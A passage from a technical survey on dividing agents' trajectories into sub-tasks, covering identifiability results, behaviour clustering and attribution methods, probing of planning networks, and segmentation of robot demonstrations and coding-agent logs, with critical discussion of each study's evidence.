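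$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k(x_{t-1}),\,\Sigma_k(x_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $\mu_k$ gives the average next state and $\Sigma_k$ the spread around it. If neither depends on the previous state, this is an ordinary hidden Markov model with normally distributed observations. The proof treats a trajectory as a mixture of all possible sequences of regimes, which for three regimes and twelve steps means 531,441 sequences. It then shows that no two different models can produce the same mixture, given these assumptions:

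- The number of regimes is finite, and the next state depends only on the current regime and the previous state, with normally distributed noise.
- Any two regimes differ in their average or their spread for at least one previous state, and they also differ in how they generate the first state.
- $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are analytic, which means they are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere.

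The proof does not require any particular pattern of switching. If the regimes follow a stationary Markov chain, in which the chance of each switch depends only on the current regime, those chances are also identifiable.

The third assumption prevents the merging that occurs in LOVE. Suppose one regime combined two parts by following the first part's rule on the left of a room and the second part's rule on the right. An analytic function that matches the first rule throughout the left side must also match it on the right, so no single regime can do this exactly. But a smooth neural network can come very close, so with limited data the merged model could fit almost as well as one that keeps the parts separate.

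Grid worlds do not meet these assumptions because their states and actions are discrete and an agent's movement changes abruptly at a wall. Recordings of a robot arm come closer to meeting them, at least while the arm moves freely, but contact with an object can cause a sudden jump. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues also cover cases where researchers observe only a function of the state, such as a camera image. If that function is piecewise linear and almost never maps two states to the same observation, and the noise distribution is known, the hidden states are identifiable up to stretching, rotating and shifting.

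*End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that the regimes' rules are identifiable up to renumbering in a recurrent version of the model, where the state can influence which regime comes next. This version matches options better, because options stop based on the state they reach.

All these results describe what unlimited data would determine if the model were correct. They don't guarantee that training will find the right regimes. A regime is also a rule of motion, which need not coincide with a part of a task.

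### Sub-tasks as selections

Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, instead start from what a subgoal is. They contrast it with the weather, which can influence a person's actions but isn't affected by them. Actions do determine whether the person reaches a subgoal such as having a picnic. If we only record people who reached it, we have in effect selected certain combinations of states and actions, so Qiu and colleagues call the subgoal a selection variable.

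Qiu and colleagues' main result is a statistical test. If the state and the action are still related once we know the value of a hidden variable, that variable must be a selection rather than a common cause, like the weather, or a step through which the state influences the action. The test assumes that the data contain no coincidental independence and that the variable has the same role throughout. They show that it can still detect a selection when common causes are also present.

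They tried it on 100 trajectories from a driving task with two routes. Given the subgoal, the state and action were strongly related (the p-value rounded to zero). The theory requires that the subgoal not affect the next state once the state and action are known, and they found no evidence that it did (p = 0.40).

The test has two limitations for explaining an agent. It needs the value of the subgoal, so it can check a proposed subgoal but can't discover one in unlabelled data. It also assumes that the state has no direct influence on the action, because Qiu and colleagues regard a policy as an inference from states to actions rather than a causal link. This assumption is wrong for a trained network, which computes the action from the observation. The state and action would usually remain related whatever variable we held fixed, so the test could wrongly identify almost any variable as a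 subgoal.

Qiu and colleagues also define sub-tasks more precisely than earlier work, as the smallest set of options that explains the trajectories, where two different policies for the same state must belong to different options. At a crossroads, for example, turning left and turning right require different subgoals. By this definition, agent B has only one sub-task, because it always behaves the same way in the same state. This agrees with what LOVE's penalty implies.

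Finding sub-tasks in practice again depends on added constraints. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm represents the data as patterns that start at certain times. Two patterns may share a section, or the algorithm may split one pattern into several smaller ones, so the researchers penalise both. They also give the algorithm the true number of sub-tasks and a maximum length.

The algorithm reaches an F1 of 99 on a version of Simple Colors that replaces the images with a single number per frame. LOVE's published F1 is 91, but that score comes from the original images.

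### Purposes that no objective can recover

Better objectives would still leave several difficulties that underspecified training does not cause. One is that different levels of detail can be equally valid. Qiu and colleagues describe a trip to New York that includes walking out of the house, which consists of standing up, taking the luggage and walking to the door. The trip itself may be part of a business engagement. Their test for selections remains valid with any number of levels, so we can't use it to choose which level to report.

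The dataset can also change which level a method finds. If every episode is a DoorKey episode, the agent never fetches the key without opening the door, so a method that looks for reusable parts is unlikely to separate the two steps. Adding episodes in which the key opens a chest makes the method more likely to separate them, because fetching the key is now part of two tasks, even if the agent fetches it exactly as before.

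Another problem is that regular patterns need not have a purpose. VTA divided videos of bouncing balls, which have no goals, at the moments when a ball hit a wall or changed colour. The agent in Kim and colleagues' maze moved at random but could turn round only near intersections, so parts found in its trajectories would reflect the maze and this restriction rather than any plan.

Statistical patterns can also fail to match the agent's purposes. A robot arm might make the same circular movement to stir a pot and to polish a lid, and a switching model would assign both to one regime. If the arm approaches a cup quickly and then slows down near it, the model could split a single attempt to pick up the cup into two regimes.

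Behaviour that serves two goals at once can't be cleanly divided between them. Suppose the agent in the running example takes a slightly longer route to the key so that it also passes a coin. The steps on that route belong to both "fetch the key" and "collect the coin", and neither goal alone explains the choice of route. CompILE, VTA and LOVE all give each step a single code once their choices are definite. A soft mask can assign 50% of a step to each of two segments, but this expresses uncertainty about where the boundary is and doesn't mean that the step belongs fully to both. The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues can in principle activate several patterns at once, but one of its penalties discourages patterns that explain the same stretch of data.

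### Useful parts without names

If the aim is to help an agent learn, the parts may not need to match anything a person would name. DDO's skills stopped at seemingly random places, with a boundary F1 of only 35, but they consistently moved towards objects, which probably helped new agents explore. LOVE's skills do stop at objects, although its codes depend mostly on where an object lies relative to the agent and hardly at all on the object's type. Locatello and colleagues' results on images also support this view, since more disentangled representations did not clearly reduce the data needed to learn later tasks.

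The reply is weaker when the aim is to explain behaviour, because the search algorithm that produced the demonstrations has no part that corresponds to a DDO skill that moves the agent towards an object and stops partway. The algorithm finds a route to each object on its list.

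## Turning segments into an explanation of the policy and testing it

Once a trajectory has been cut into segments, explaining why the agent acted as it did still requires grouping the segments that show the same behaviour, naming the groups, linking the policy's actions to them and testing whether the links hold. Rishav and colleagues worked through the first three steps in detail, but the testing is harder.

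### Grouping time steps into behaviours

Their method starts with a vector-quantised autoencoder, whose codes must come from a codebook of learned vectors. A Transformer encoder reads the states and actions up to step $t$ and produces a vector $z_t$, which the model replaces with the nearest codebook vector:

$$q(z_t) = \arg\min_{c_i}\|z_t - c_i\|^2.$$

Each step's token is the index of its codebook vector. A decoder predicts the following states from the tokens. Training penalises errors in these predictions and any gap between $z_t$ and its codebook vector.

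The encoder cannot read later steps, so in the running example nothing at step 9 can change the token at step 4. SloTTAr doesn't have this advantage. But the decoder predicts states, whereas CompILE and LOVE predict actions, so the tokens have to record whatever helps to predict the environment, including events that the agent did not choose. In the Atari game Seaquest, one of the resulting behaviours is "agent killed".

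Similar behaviour can still get different tokens, because small differences in earlier steps affect $z_t$. Rishav and colleagues therefore build a graph with one node per codebook vector and weight the edge from $c_i$ to $c_j$ by

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\|c_i - c_j\|^2,$$

where Count is the normalised frequency with which one token follows the other. Counts alone could merge two behaviours that often follow each other, while distances alone would ignore the order of events. The setting $\lambda$ balances the two.

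Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The method adds the weights in both directions to get a similarity matrix $S$ and computes $L = D - S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. If the graph were three connected groups with no links between them, $L$ would have three eigenvalues equal to zero, and adding weak links would raise two of these only slightly. The largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues therefore suggests how many groups there are. The eigenvectors give each node coordinates in a low-dimensional space, where k-means clusters the nodes. A segment is a run of steps whose tokens belong to the same cluster.

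Rishav and colleagues write that the distance term groups similar behaviours together, but the printed edge weight grows with distance, so it favours grouping dissimilar ones. Suppose code A is followed by code B 30% of the time and by code C 10% of the time, and A is 0.5 away from B and 2 away from C. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the weight is 0.40 for A and B and 1.70 for A and C. The link between A and C is about four times as strong, even though they are less similar and less often adjacent in time. Replacing the squared distance $d^2$ with a quantity that shrinks as codes move apart, such as $e^{-d^2}$, would give 0.61 and 0.11. The error may be only in the printed formula, so anyone who uses the method should check what the released code computes before interpreting the clusters.

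The error would matter least in the smallest test environment, a grid world with lava and two goals. The codebook there has 16 vectors and the method found 12 clusters, so at least eight clusters contain a single vector and the graph merges very little.

### Naming the clusters

Rishav and colleagues tested the method on stored trajectories from agents trained to at most a third of the best performance. They used the lava grid; Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface for oxygen; and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with a front and a hind leg.

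| Environment | Codebook size | $\lambda$ | Clusters | Examples of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.7 | 10 | leaping and accelerating; falling with recovery |
| Seaquest | 128 | 0.6 | 10 | moving left; filling oxygen |
| Lava grid | 16 | 0.4 | 12 | crossing lava; approaching or landing on goals |

Some of these names are informative. A Seaquest player would recognise "filling oxygen" as part of the game, and the method found this behaviour without reward or labels. Many of the other names are not very informative. In the lava grid, five of the twelve clusters have names that mention exploration, and two are called "transition stage". In Seaquest, three clusters share the name "exploration variety", so a reader learns nothing from being told that an action belongs to one of them rather than another.

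Rishav and colleagues attribute the repeated exploration clusters to the data, since partly trained agents still explore a lot. But "exploration" also suggests that the agent is looking for something. A half-trained agent that wanders because its action probabilities are nearly equal would get the same name as one that searches systematically. The name would help explain only the systematic agent's behaviour, because only that agent has a purpose.

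The names are also uncertain. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters, such as cluster 5 of the lava grid, are hard to verify by eye, yet they list that cluster as "stuck at obstacle/wall". They describe cluster 1 of HalfCheetah as running on the hind legs in the list but on the front legs in a figure caption. This may be a slip, but the method provides no way to tell which description is right.

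It would be better to have one group of people name the clusters from half the episodes and another group use those names to sort segments from the other half. If the second group often puts segments in the wrong cluster, the names are too vague or the clusters are not distinct. Even correct sorting would only show that the names fit how the segments look. Naming CompILE's codes from single episodes had the same limit.

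Rishav and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to get clusters that people could interpret, which makes the clusters' interpretability weaker evidence. They settled on 0.4 for the lava grid because it gave the largest number of clusters and the most distinct ones, and they note that other values may also yield clusters that show some form of behaviour. After such a search, we would expect the clusters to look meaningful whether or not they reflect anything in the agent. Tuning $\lambda$ this way is reasonable for a tool meant to produce readable summaries, but supporting the claim that behaviour naturally falls into these parts would require either fixing $\lambda$ in advance or using new judges and new data.

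### Crediting an action to a behaviour

To explain a policy's action, Rishav and colleagues train a policy $\pi$ on the whole dataset and clone a separate model $M_k$ from the segments in each cluster $k$. They then credit the action to the cluster whose clone comes closest to it. For discrete actions, the measure is the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities $p_a$ and those of the clone, $p_k$:

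$$k^* = \arg\min_k\Big(-\sum_j p_{a,j}\log p_{k,j}\Big).$$

For continuous actions, such as the forces at HalfCheetah's joints, they use the mean squared difference.

At step 7 of the running example, the agent moves forward on its way to the door. The probabilities below are made up, and the agent has three possible actions to keep the example simple.

| | Forward | Left | Right | Cross-entropy |
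|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| Clone for "fetch the key" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Clone for "open the door" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Clone for "reach the goal" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The method attributes the step to "open the door", which seems right, but only by a tiny margin, because moving forward fits all three behaviours. The rule always picks one behaviour, even when every clone fits badly or several fit about equally well, so an explanation should also report the second-best match and the margin.

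The clones also have to make predictions outside their training data. In this example, the clone for "fetch the key" was never trained on a state in which the agent already holds the key. Its prediction at step 7 therefore depends on how its network happens to generalise, and a different random start could change which clone wins.

*Policy-based trajectory clustering* uses cloned policies to form the groups. The PG-Kmeans algorithm in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* alternates between cloning a policy for each group and assigning every trajectory to a group according to the probability that each policy gives it. The paper proves that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps and analyses why the best grouping can be ambiguous. If two policies differ only at a crossroads, a trajectory that never reaches the crossroads fits both equally well. A single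 action provides even less evidence than a whole trajectory about which policy produced it.

Rishav and colleagues also want attribution to show where the policy learned an action. Similar outputs are not enough, because moving forward at step 7 may resemble the "open the door" segments even if the policy would have learned to do it from the other segments alone. A direct test would be to remove one cluster's segments from the dataset, retrain the policy and check whether the action changes more than it does after removing the same number of random steps.

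In the first version of the paper, Rishav and colleagues report that attribution was highly accurate, but they support this with examples rather than an accuracy figure. In the journal version, published later in 2025, they test their method in four environments and report that it beats trajectory-level baselines on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. This is evidence that shorter units make better explanations than whole trajectories. To show that these particular units matter, one would also have to compare them with arbitrary segments of the same length.

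Human preference is the least informative of the three for judging whether an explanation is faithful, because people can prefer a clear explanation that is wrong. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople had trouble noticing false statements in generated written explanations of agents' behaviour.

### The same segments without subgoals

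The main argument against reading mechanisms from segments is that a policy with no memory can produce the whole sequence of key, door and goal. The following rules generate the running example, with "towards" standing for a step along the shortest path:

1. If the agent has no key and one is directly ahead, pick it up.
2. If it has no key and none is ahead, move towards the key.
3. If it holds the key and the closed door is ahead, toggle the door.
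4. If it holds the key and the door is closed but not ahead, move towards the door.
5. If the door is open, move towards the goal.

These are the rules of agent B, the agent from the first section that stores no subgoal. The environment's state records the agent's progress instead. The boundaries at steps 4 and 9 appear because picking up the key and opening the door change that state, and a different rule then applies.

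These rules could arguably count as subgoals, since rule 2 is about the key and rule 4 is about the door. Similarly, a neural network without memory could recompute a value for "heading to the key" at every step and use it to choose the action. The segments would then correspond to something the network computes but doesn't store. Another network could produce identical trajectories by mapping each observation to an action through many small associations, with no value that represents a target. Segments may therefore describe a policy's mechanism correctly, but the trajectories alone can't show whether they do.

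It also doesn't make segments less useful as descriptions. "It has the key, so it will go to the door" is good enough for predicting what agent B will do next. The mechanism becomes important when a situation arises that the recorded episodes didn't cover, such as a door that closes again after the agent has passed through it. Agent B would turn round to open it, since rule 4 applies again, while an agent that had replaced "door" with "goal" in its memory might walk on.

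### Predicting actions from segment labels

A segment label should at least help to predict actions that the segmentation model did not use. The simplest way to test this is to train two predictors on some episodes, one given only the current state and the other given the state and the label, and compare their losses on other episodes. At a fork where the agent goes left or right equally often, a predictor with only the state has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, per decision. If the label reveals which way the agent is heading, the loss can fall to zero.

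The label must come from before the action. In the method of Rishav and colleagues, the encoder reads the action at step $t$ when it computes the token for step $t$, and CompILE and SloTTAr use the whole trajectory. A token that simply meant "toggle" would predict toggles perfectly. Using the label from step $t-1$, computed from the steps up to then, removes this leak. For a policy without memory, that label $c_{t-1}$ then cannot help at all:

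$$P(a_t \mid s_t, c_{t-1}) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

because the past can affect the policy's choice only through the current state. A clear improvement from the label, with a good enough predictor for the state alone, is therefore evidence against a purely reactive policy.

If a segment label helps predict the agent's actions beyond what the current state predicts, that is not yet evidence of subgoals. When an agent sees only part of the map, remembering where the door is will also make it easier to predict from its past. It is just as hard to interpret a label that adds nothing. Agent A does store its current subgoal, and that subgoal is "door" exactly when the agent holds the key and the door is closed. On normal episodes the state already reveals the subgoal, so the label doesn't improve the prediction even though the subgoal is real.

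Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression*, show that the skills an agent uses don't fully explain its performance. They use a skill extractor based on LOVE to get a skill and a boundary variable for every step, and a small Transformer combines these into one vector for the trajectory. A decoder then predicts each action from that vector and the current state. The data come from policies of different ability, and the vector is meant to capture how they differ. When Ge and colleagues instead averaged the skills in a trajectory, the average did not contain enough information to reproduce the return of the demonstrations. Two agents may use the same skills in the same proportions and still differ in how well they do the task.

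Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on agents whose policies they had written themselves, so they knew which strategies the agents followed. In a simulated search and rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic heals victims. Under the "rescue" strategy the agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as possible, and under "search" they explore all the rooms first. In some states both strategies lead to the same next move, so seeing a single action there doesn't reveal which strategy the agents are following.

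To explain an action, Zhang and colleagues first train a decision tree to imitate the agent. They then give a language model the conditions the tree checks in the current state, such as whether a room is unexplored. One comparison model receives sampled states and actions instead, and another receives neither. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the agent's strategy and its next action in the ambiguous states, with 20 cases in each cell.

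| Information given to GPT-4 | Rescue: strategy | Rescue: next action | Search: strategy | Search: next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions from the tree | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Sampled states and actions | 60% | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Neither | 70% | 80% | 0% | 30% |

The tree makes a large difference under the search strategy. GPT-4 may have assumed that a rescuer who can see rubble intends to clear it, which would help its answers under the rescue strategy but lead to wrong answers under the search strategy. The tree's conditions correct this because a search agent's tree checks for unexplored rooms, not rubble. But the conditions don't always help. When agents using the rescue strategy pursued a short-term goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40% of cases with the conditions and 75% with the sampled states and actions.

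People who read the tree-based explanations also predicted the agents' future actions more accurately, which is a better test than asking whether they liked the explanations. However, the tree describes a copy of the agent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree does not explicitly model causes. It also has no memory, so the tree of an agent like A would describe an agent like B. Using hand-written policies gives reliable answers about strategy, but a trained network may not follow rules that fit in a short list.

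Predicting what the agent does after a deliberate change is a more demanding test. If the explanation is that the agent moved forward to fetch the key, a reader should be able to predict where it goes when someone moves the key. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* uses this kind of test on language models. Its pipeline finds unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and records how the behaviour changes. Automated investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted these changes no better than investigators that only read the transcript. For segments, the equivalent baseline is a reader who has the full trajectory but no labels. If adding the labels doesn't improve that reader's predictions, they shorten the record without explaining more about the policy.

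### Changing the inputs one phase at a time

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, use segments to decide when to interfere with a policy's inputs. They study OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction into arm movements. They test it on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. For each task, they split one successful run into phases at the points where the movement changes.

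Their change detector examines each component of the action separately. For a possible cut with $n_L$ steps before it and $n_R$ after it, it computes

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L+n_R}}\;\big|\bar a_{\text{before}} - \bar a_{\text{after}}\big|,$$

where the means are in units of that component's standard deviation. In a run of 40 steps, if the mean changes by 1.8 units after 21 steps, $C$ is 5.7, which is above their threshold of 5.

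A cut at step 21 would still be an invalid place to intervene, because the policy produces eight actions from each set of inputs. It is queried at steps 0, 8, 16 and 24, so the inputs at step 16 fix the actions for steps 16 to 23. Blanking the camera at step 21 would have no effect until step 24. Kim and Park therefore move each cut to the nearest query, here step 24, and say that the resulting phases are units for intervention, not meaningful skills.

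The policy selected the new movement at step 16, five steps before its actions changed, so a boundary in behaviour can differ from the moment of decision. Rounding the cut to step 24 also assigns the inputs that produced the change to the earlier phase. Someone who reads the phases as stages of the policy's decision process would therefore attribute the change to the wrong phase.

A block is one type of input during one phase, for example the wrist camera during phase 2. To measure what a block contributes, Kim and Park replace some of the inputs, for example by substituting an average image for the real one, and run the policy again from the same starting position. An early change can affect everything after it, because the robot continues from wherever its altered behaviour has led. Each block's score is its Shapley value, which is how much adding the block raises the success rate, averaged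 over all possible orders of adding the blocks. Suppose the success rate is 0 without blocks A and B, 0.2 with only A, 0.1 with only B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5, and B's is 0.4.

Five phases and four types of input give 20 blocks and over a million possible combinations. Instead of running them all, Kim and Park sample 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 runs. In a small artificial problem where they could compute the exact values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

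The most important type of input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the tasks that vary the goal, the written instruction contributed most clearly at the start, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. These results show what the policy needs at each stage, which segmenting its movements could not show.

To test the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the top one to five blocks and measured the loss of success (deletion), then kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained (insertion). Higher values on both measures indicate a better ranking.

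| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success after replacing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Running the task to the end is clearly better at identifying important inputs than measuring how much the next action changes. The difference between ranking over all phases and ranking within each phase was not statistically clear. The low insertion scores show that the robot rarely succeeds with so few inputs intact.

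Kim and Park also tested whether the boundaries matter by removing the type of input that each version of the method ranked highest. Success fell by 0.915 when the method ignored phases, by 0.931 with evenly spaced phases and by 0.948 with phases based on changes in movement. The gain from movement-based boundaries over evenly spaced ones is reliable but only 0.017. The test also adds up each input's scores across phases before removing it throughout the episode, so it shows little about whether the method gets the timing right.

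The effects of inputs in different phases also depended on each other. In new runs, pairs chosen because they seemed to complement each other still did, with an average joint effect 0.182 above the sum of their separate effects. Pairs that seemed redundant were less consistent, but their joint effect was still 0.066 below the sum on average. Among 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction, the later input's contribution rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier input was missing. This rise is less impressive than it sounds, because a negative interaction means by definition that the later input contributes more without the earlier one.

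In an average of 62.5% of the redundant pairs across tasks, later input rescued the task even though the arm did not return to its original path. The segments of one successful run therefore reveal little about what else the policy can do. Kim and Park keep the phase boundaries at fixed times in every altered run, so if the robot is slow to find an object, the phase labelled "later" may begin while the robot is still searching. They also tested only one policy, in simulation, with one reference run per task.

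Changing an input would also distinguish agent A from agent B. If we set the "holding the key" input to false at step 7, agent B would go back to look for a key, because rule 2 would now apply. Agent A would continue to the door, because that is the subgoal in its memory.

### Looking for variables that switch inside the network

The most direct evidence would be an internal variable that changes at segment boundaries and controls what the agent does. Researchers have looked for such variables in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

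Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied DRC, a recurrent network trained on reward alone, with no built-in planning procedure. They trained probes, which are simple models, to detect concepts relevant to planning in the network's internal activity. They then traced how plans form in that activity and altered it to check that the agent's behaviour also changed. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. Bush and colleagues call this the first mechanistic evidence that such agents can learn to plan.

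The interventions matter because a probe can predict a concept well from information that the network doesn't use. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measures a probe's causal effect as the fraction of cases in which changing the hidden state along the probe makes the agent act accordingly. Most of its probes predicted their concepts well, but most had little causal effect. Only the probe for the directions in which boxes will move had a strong effect, and the probe for the agent's own directions had a mild one. When two plans were equally good, intervening through the probes could lock the network into one of them.

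These results suggest that reading "fetch the key" from a network's activity would not prove that the network uses that subgoal. They also suggest that the segments may be organised around the wrong thing, because a segmentation model works from the agent's moves, while the variable with the strongest effect in the Sokoban network concerns the boxes. Bush and colleagues found that the agent's planning strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends of the problem. A network that works on several parts of a plan at once may have no single variable that switches when one box is in place.

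In the running example, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish "key" from "door" and check whether its output changes after step 4. The probe would probably work for both agents, because agent B's network has to represent whether it holds the key. Pushing the network's activity towards "key" at step 7 could turn both agents round. At the next step, agent B's observation would restore the correct value, so it would resume walking to the door, but agent A would keep looking for a key because the change had overwritten its memory. The researcher should also push the activity by the same amount in random directions, since a large enough disturbance could change the action whatever its direction.

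Kobayashi and colleagues' evidence comes closer to linking boundaries with the model's internals. They added a gate that switches between codes, which act on the action predictor's internal activity. When they froze the predictor before adding the gate, the switches coincided with changes of subgoal. Because the predictor was frozen, it must have already learned representations that a code could steer towards one subgoal and then another.

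Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to choose codes instead of individual outputs, a method they call internal RL. It learned from sparse rewards where standard fine-tuning failed. Standard fine-tuning explores by varying one output at a time, so it rarely completes a long sequence by chance, whereas one code can guide the predictor for many steps. This is strong evidence that the codes control extended behaviour rather than just label it.

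But the gate and the codes were added and trained to steer the predictor, so their success doesn't show that the predictor itself represents subgoals. Testing whether it switches subgoals on its own would require removing the gate, letting the predictor act alone, and checking whether its activity moves from one code's direction to the next at the same boundaries. If that movement causes the switch, reversing it should send the agent back to its previous subgoal.

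## Applying segmentation to robots and language-model agents

Most of the boundary scores in earlier sections come from grid worlds where one or two actions, such as "pickup", mark the boundaries between sub-routines. A robot arm has no such actions, because each of its actions is a set of continuous numbers. A language-model agent, which works by writing text and calling tools such as a file search or a test run, may use the same command for several purposes. Researchers have therefore taken boundaries from other signals, or had a person or a language model supply them.

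### Events that stand in for a delimiter action

The opening and closing of a robot's gripper is the closest equivalent to a delimiter action. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) cuts demonstrations at gripper events into seven kinds of segment, such as grasp, carry and return home. If no existing skill can reproduce a segment, a language model writes a program for it. The system tries the program on the same segment in up to three other demonstrations, where the object is at least 5 cm from its original position, and rejects it if it works in none of them. This prevents the system from accepting a program that only replays one recorded movement. LOVE tries to avoid a similar problem, in which each whole trajectory becomes a single skill.

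Gripper events are less useful for finding boundaries when a task involves pushing or turning. In *CycleVLA* (2026), a language model proposed boundaries from a list of the arm's basic movements, and five people corrected the times. Tasks with a lot of rotation and less distinct gripper changes were harder to divide. Such corrections probably understate how much people disagree with the model, because someone shown a plausible boundary may accept it even if they would have put it elsewhere.

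Prediction error is another possible signal of a boundary between skills. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* justifies using it by assuming that the agent rarely switches skills, acts confidently within each one, and does something unexpected when it switches. A robot that hesitates between two ways of grasping a cup breaks the second assumption, so the method could place a boundary in the middle of the grasp.

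### Cutting where a learned reward changes

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, take boundaries from a reward that a network learns from video. The videos contain no record of the robot's actions. For each frame, the system lists the objects and their positions, removes the robot, and turns the rest into a vector $z_t$. Training brings together the vectors for similar stages of different demonstrations. The main part of the reward is then the negative distance to the average final frame:

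$$r_t = -\lVert z_t - z_{\text{goal}}\rVert.$$

Suppose the task is to open a box and put two shoes in it. While the arm reaches for the lid, the objects don't move and the reward stays level. The reward rises when the lid opens and again as each shoe goes in. GORDON cuts the trajectory where the slope of the reward curve changes sharply, so the user doesn't have to set the number of parts.

Protopapa and colleagues plot the cuts for three tasks next to the sub-task endings marked by the simulator. They write that the two largely coincide, but they give no boundary score, and the simulator's marks are not human judgements. The simulator also supplied the objects' positions and names, which a real robot would have to detect from camera images.

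GORDON uses the segments to train new policies. It learns a separate reward and policy for each segment, then runs the policies in order. Across four long tasks, it succeeded 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 49.0% for policies trained on hand-written sub-tasks and rewards. The two systems differ in their rewards as well as their boundaries, so we can't attribute the gap to the boundaries. In the shoe task, GORDON's success rate fell from 81.5% to 0 without the extra reward for completing a sub-task. Training with the same kind of learned reward on evenly spaced segments would show how much the choice of boundaries contributes.

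GORDON is also poorly suited to explaining the demonstrator. It ignores the robot and its actions, so two robots that moved the objects in the same way would get the same cuts even if they chose their movements differently.

### Scores on robot demonstrations

*DexStitch* (2026) reports more complete scores, for a classifier trained on labelled examples to divide videos of people handling objects so that a robot can learn from them. After training on 216 episodes, the classifier found 242 segments in 24 new episodes, compared with 241 in the reference, and got the order of skills right in all but one episode. Two vision-language models, which process images and text, received the same list of skills but no training examples. The largest gap was in recognising movement between skills, where the classifier had an F1 of 89 and the other models had 41 and 18. When the person was holding an object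 in view of the camera, these two models tended to name a manipulation skill even if the hand was only moving on to the next skill. They have only seven and eight billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

Long demonstrations are much harder to segment than short ones. *RoboAtom* (2026) tests a model that labels robot trajectories with 15 predefined skills. A predicted segment counts as correct only if it has an overlap of at least 0.7 with a reference segment. The model's F1 was 71.1 on trajectories with about two segments on average, 43.7 on those with about six and 17.3 on those with 23. A user who checked the model only on short demonstrations would badly overestimate how well it divides long ones.

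These two models learn from a fixed list of skills, so their scores don't show that unsupervised methods find the same parts. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) comes closer to unsupervised segmentation. It cuts unlabelled demonstrations with a vector-quantised autoencoder, refines the boundaries and clusters the segments. A plot of the clusters shows stable centres for the main sub-tasks, but segments of the same sub-task vary considerably around them.

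All of these systems use segments to train robots, whereas Kim and Park use them to study an existing policy.

### Phases that researchers define in advance

Researchers who study coding agents often start with a list of phases. *AgentLens* (2026) uses exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). Its rules keep track of earlier edits because the same tool can be used in different phases. Reading a test file is exploration if the agent has not yet changed anything, but may be verification afterwards. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses a different list, in which an edit that follows a failed test counts as debugging. Neither method is unsupervised, because people chose the phases and wrote the rules.

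An invented log of an agent fixing a program shows how much this choice matters. The last column gives the agent's current guess about what is causing the bug.

| Step | Action | Phase in *AgentLens* | Phase in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* | Agent's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the error | Exploration | Orientation | The date parser is wrong |
| 2 | Read the parser | Exploration | Orientation | The date parser is wrong |
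| 3 | Edit the parser | Implementation | Implementation | The date parser is wrong |
| 4 | Run tests, which fail | Verification | Validation | The date parser is wrong |
| 5 | Edit the time zone | Implementation | Debugging | The time zone is wrong |
| 6 | Run tests, which pass | Verification | Validation | The time zone is wrong |

The two lists of phases have the same cuts here but label step 5 differently. Dividing the log by hypothesis leaves only one cut, after step 4. Someone who wants to know how the agent spent its time may prefer the phases, but the hypotheses better explain why it edited two different parts of the program.

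Human annotation has similar limits. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), two of the researchers and the language model GPT-5 independently assigned each action to a predefined phase. When the labels differed, the researchers agreed on one after considering the model's reasoning. This procedure gives each action a single label but does not measure how often the annotators initially agreed.

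In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) assigned every step of 3,326 runs by coding agents to one of five stages, from checking the environment to verifying the result. Two people independently annotated 15% of the runs. Their agreement on which step set off a failure was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, but this does not measure how well they would agree on where one stage ends and the next begins.

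Li and colleagues found that in unsuccessful runs, agents spent more of their effort on early setup and repeated inspection, often after committing to a wrong idea. This may be a habit of failing agents, or the failed tasks may have been harder and needed more setup and inspection.

### Letting a language model name the parts

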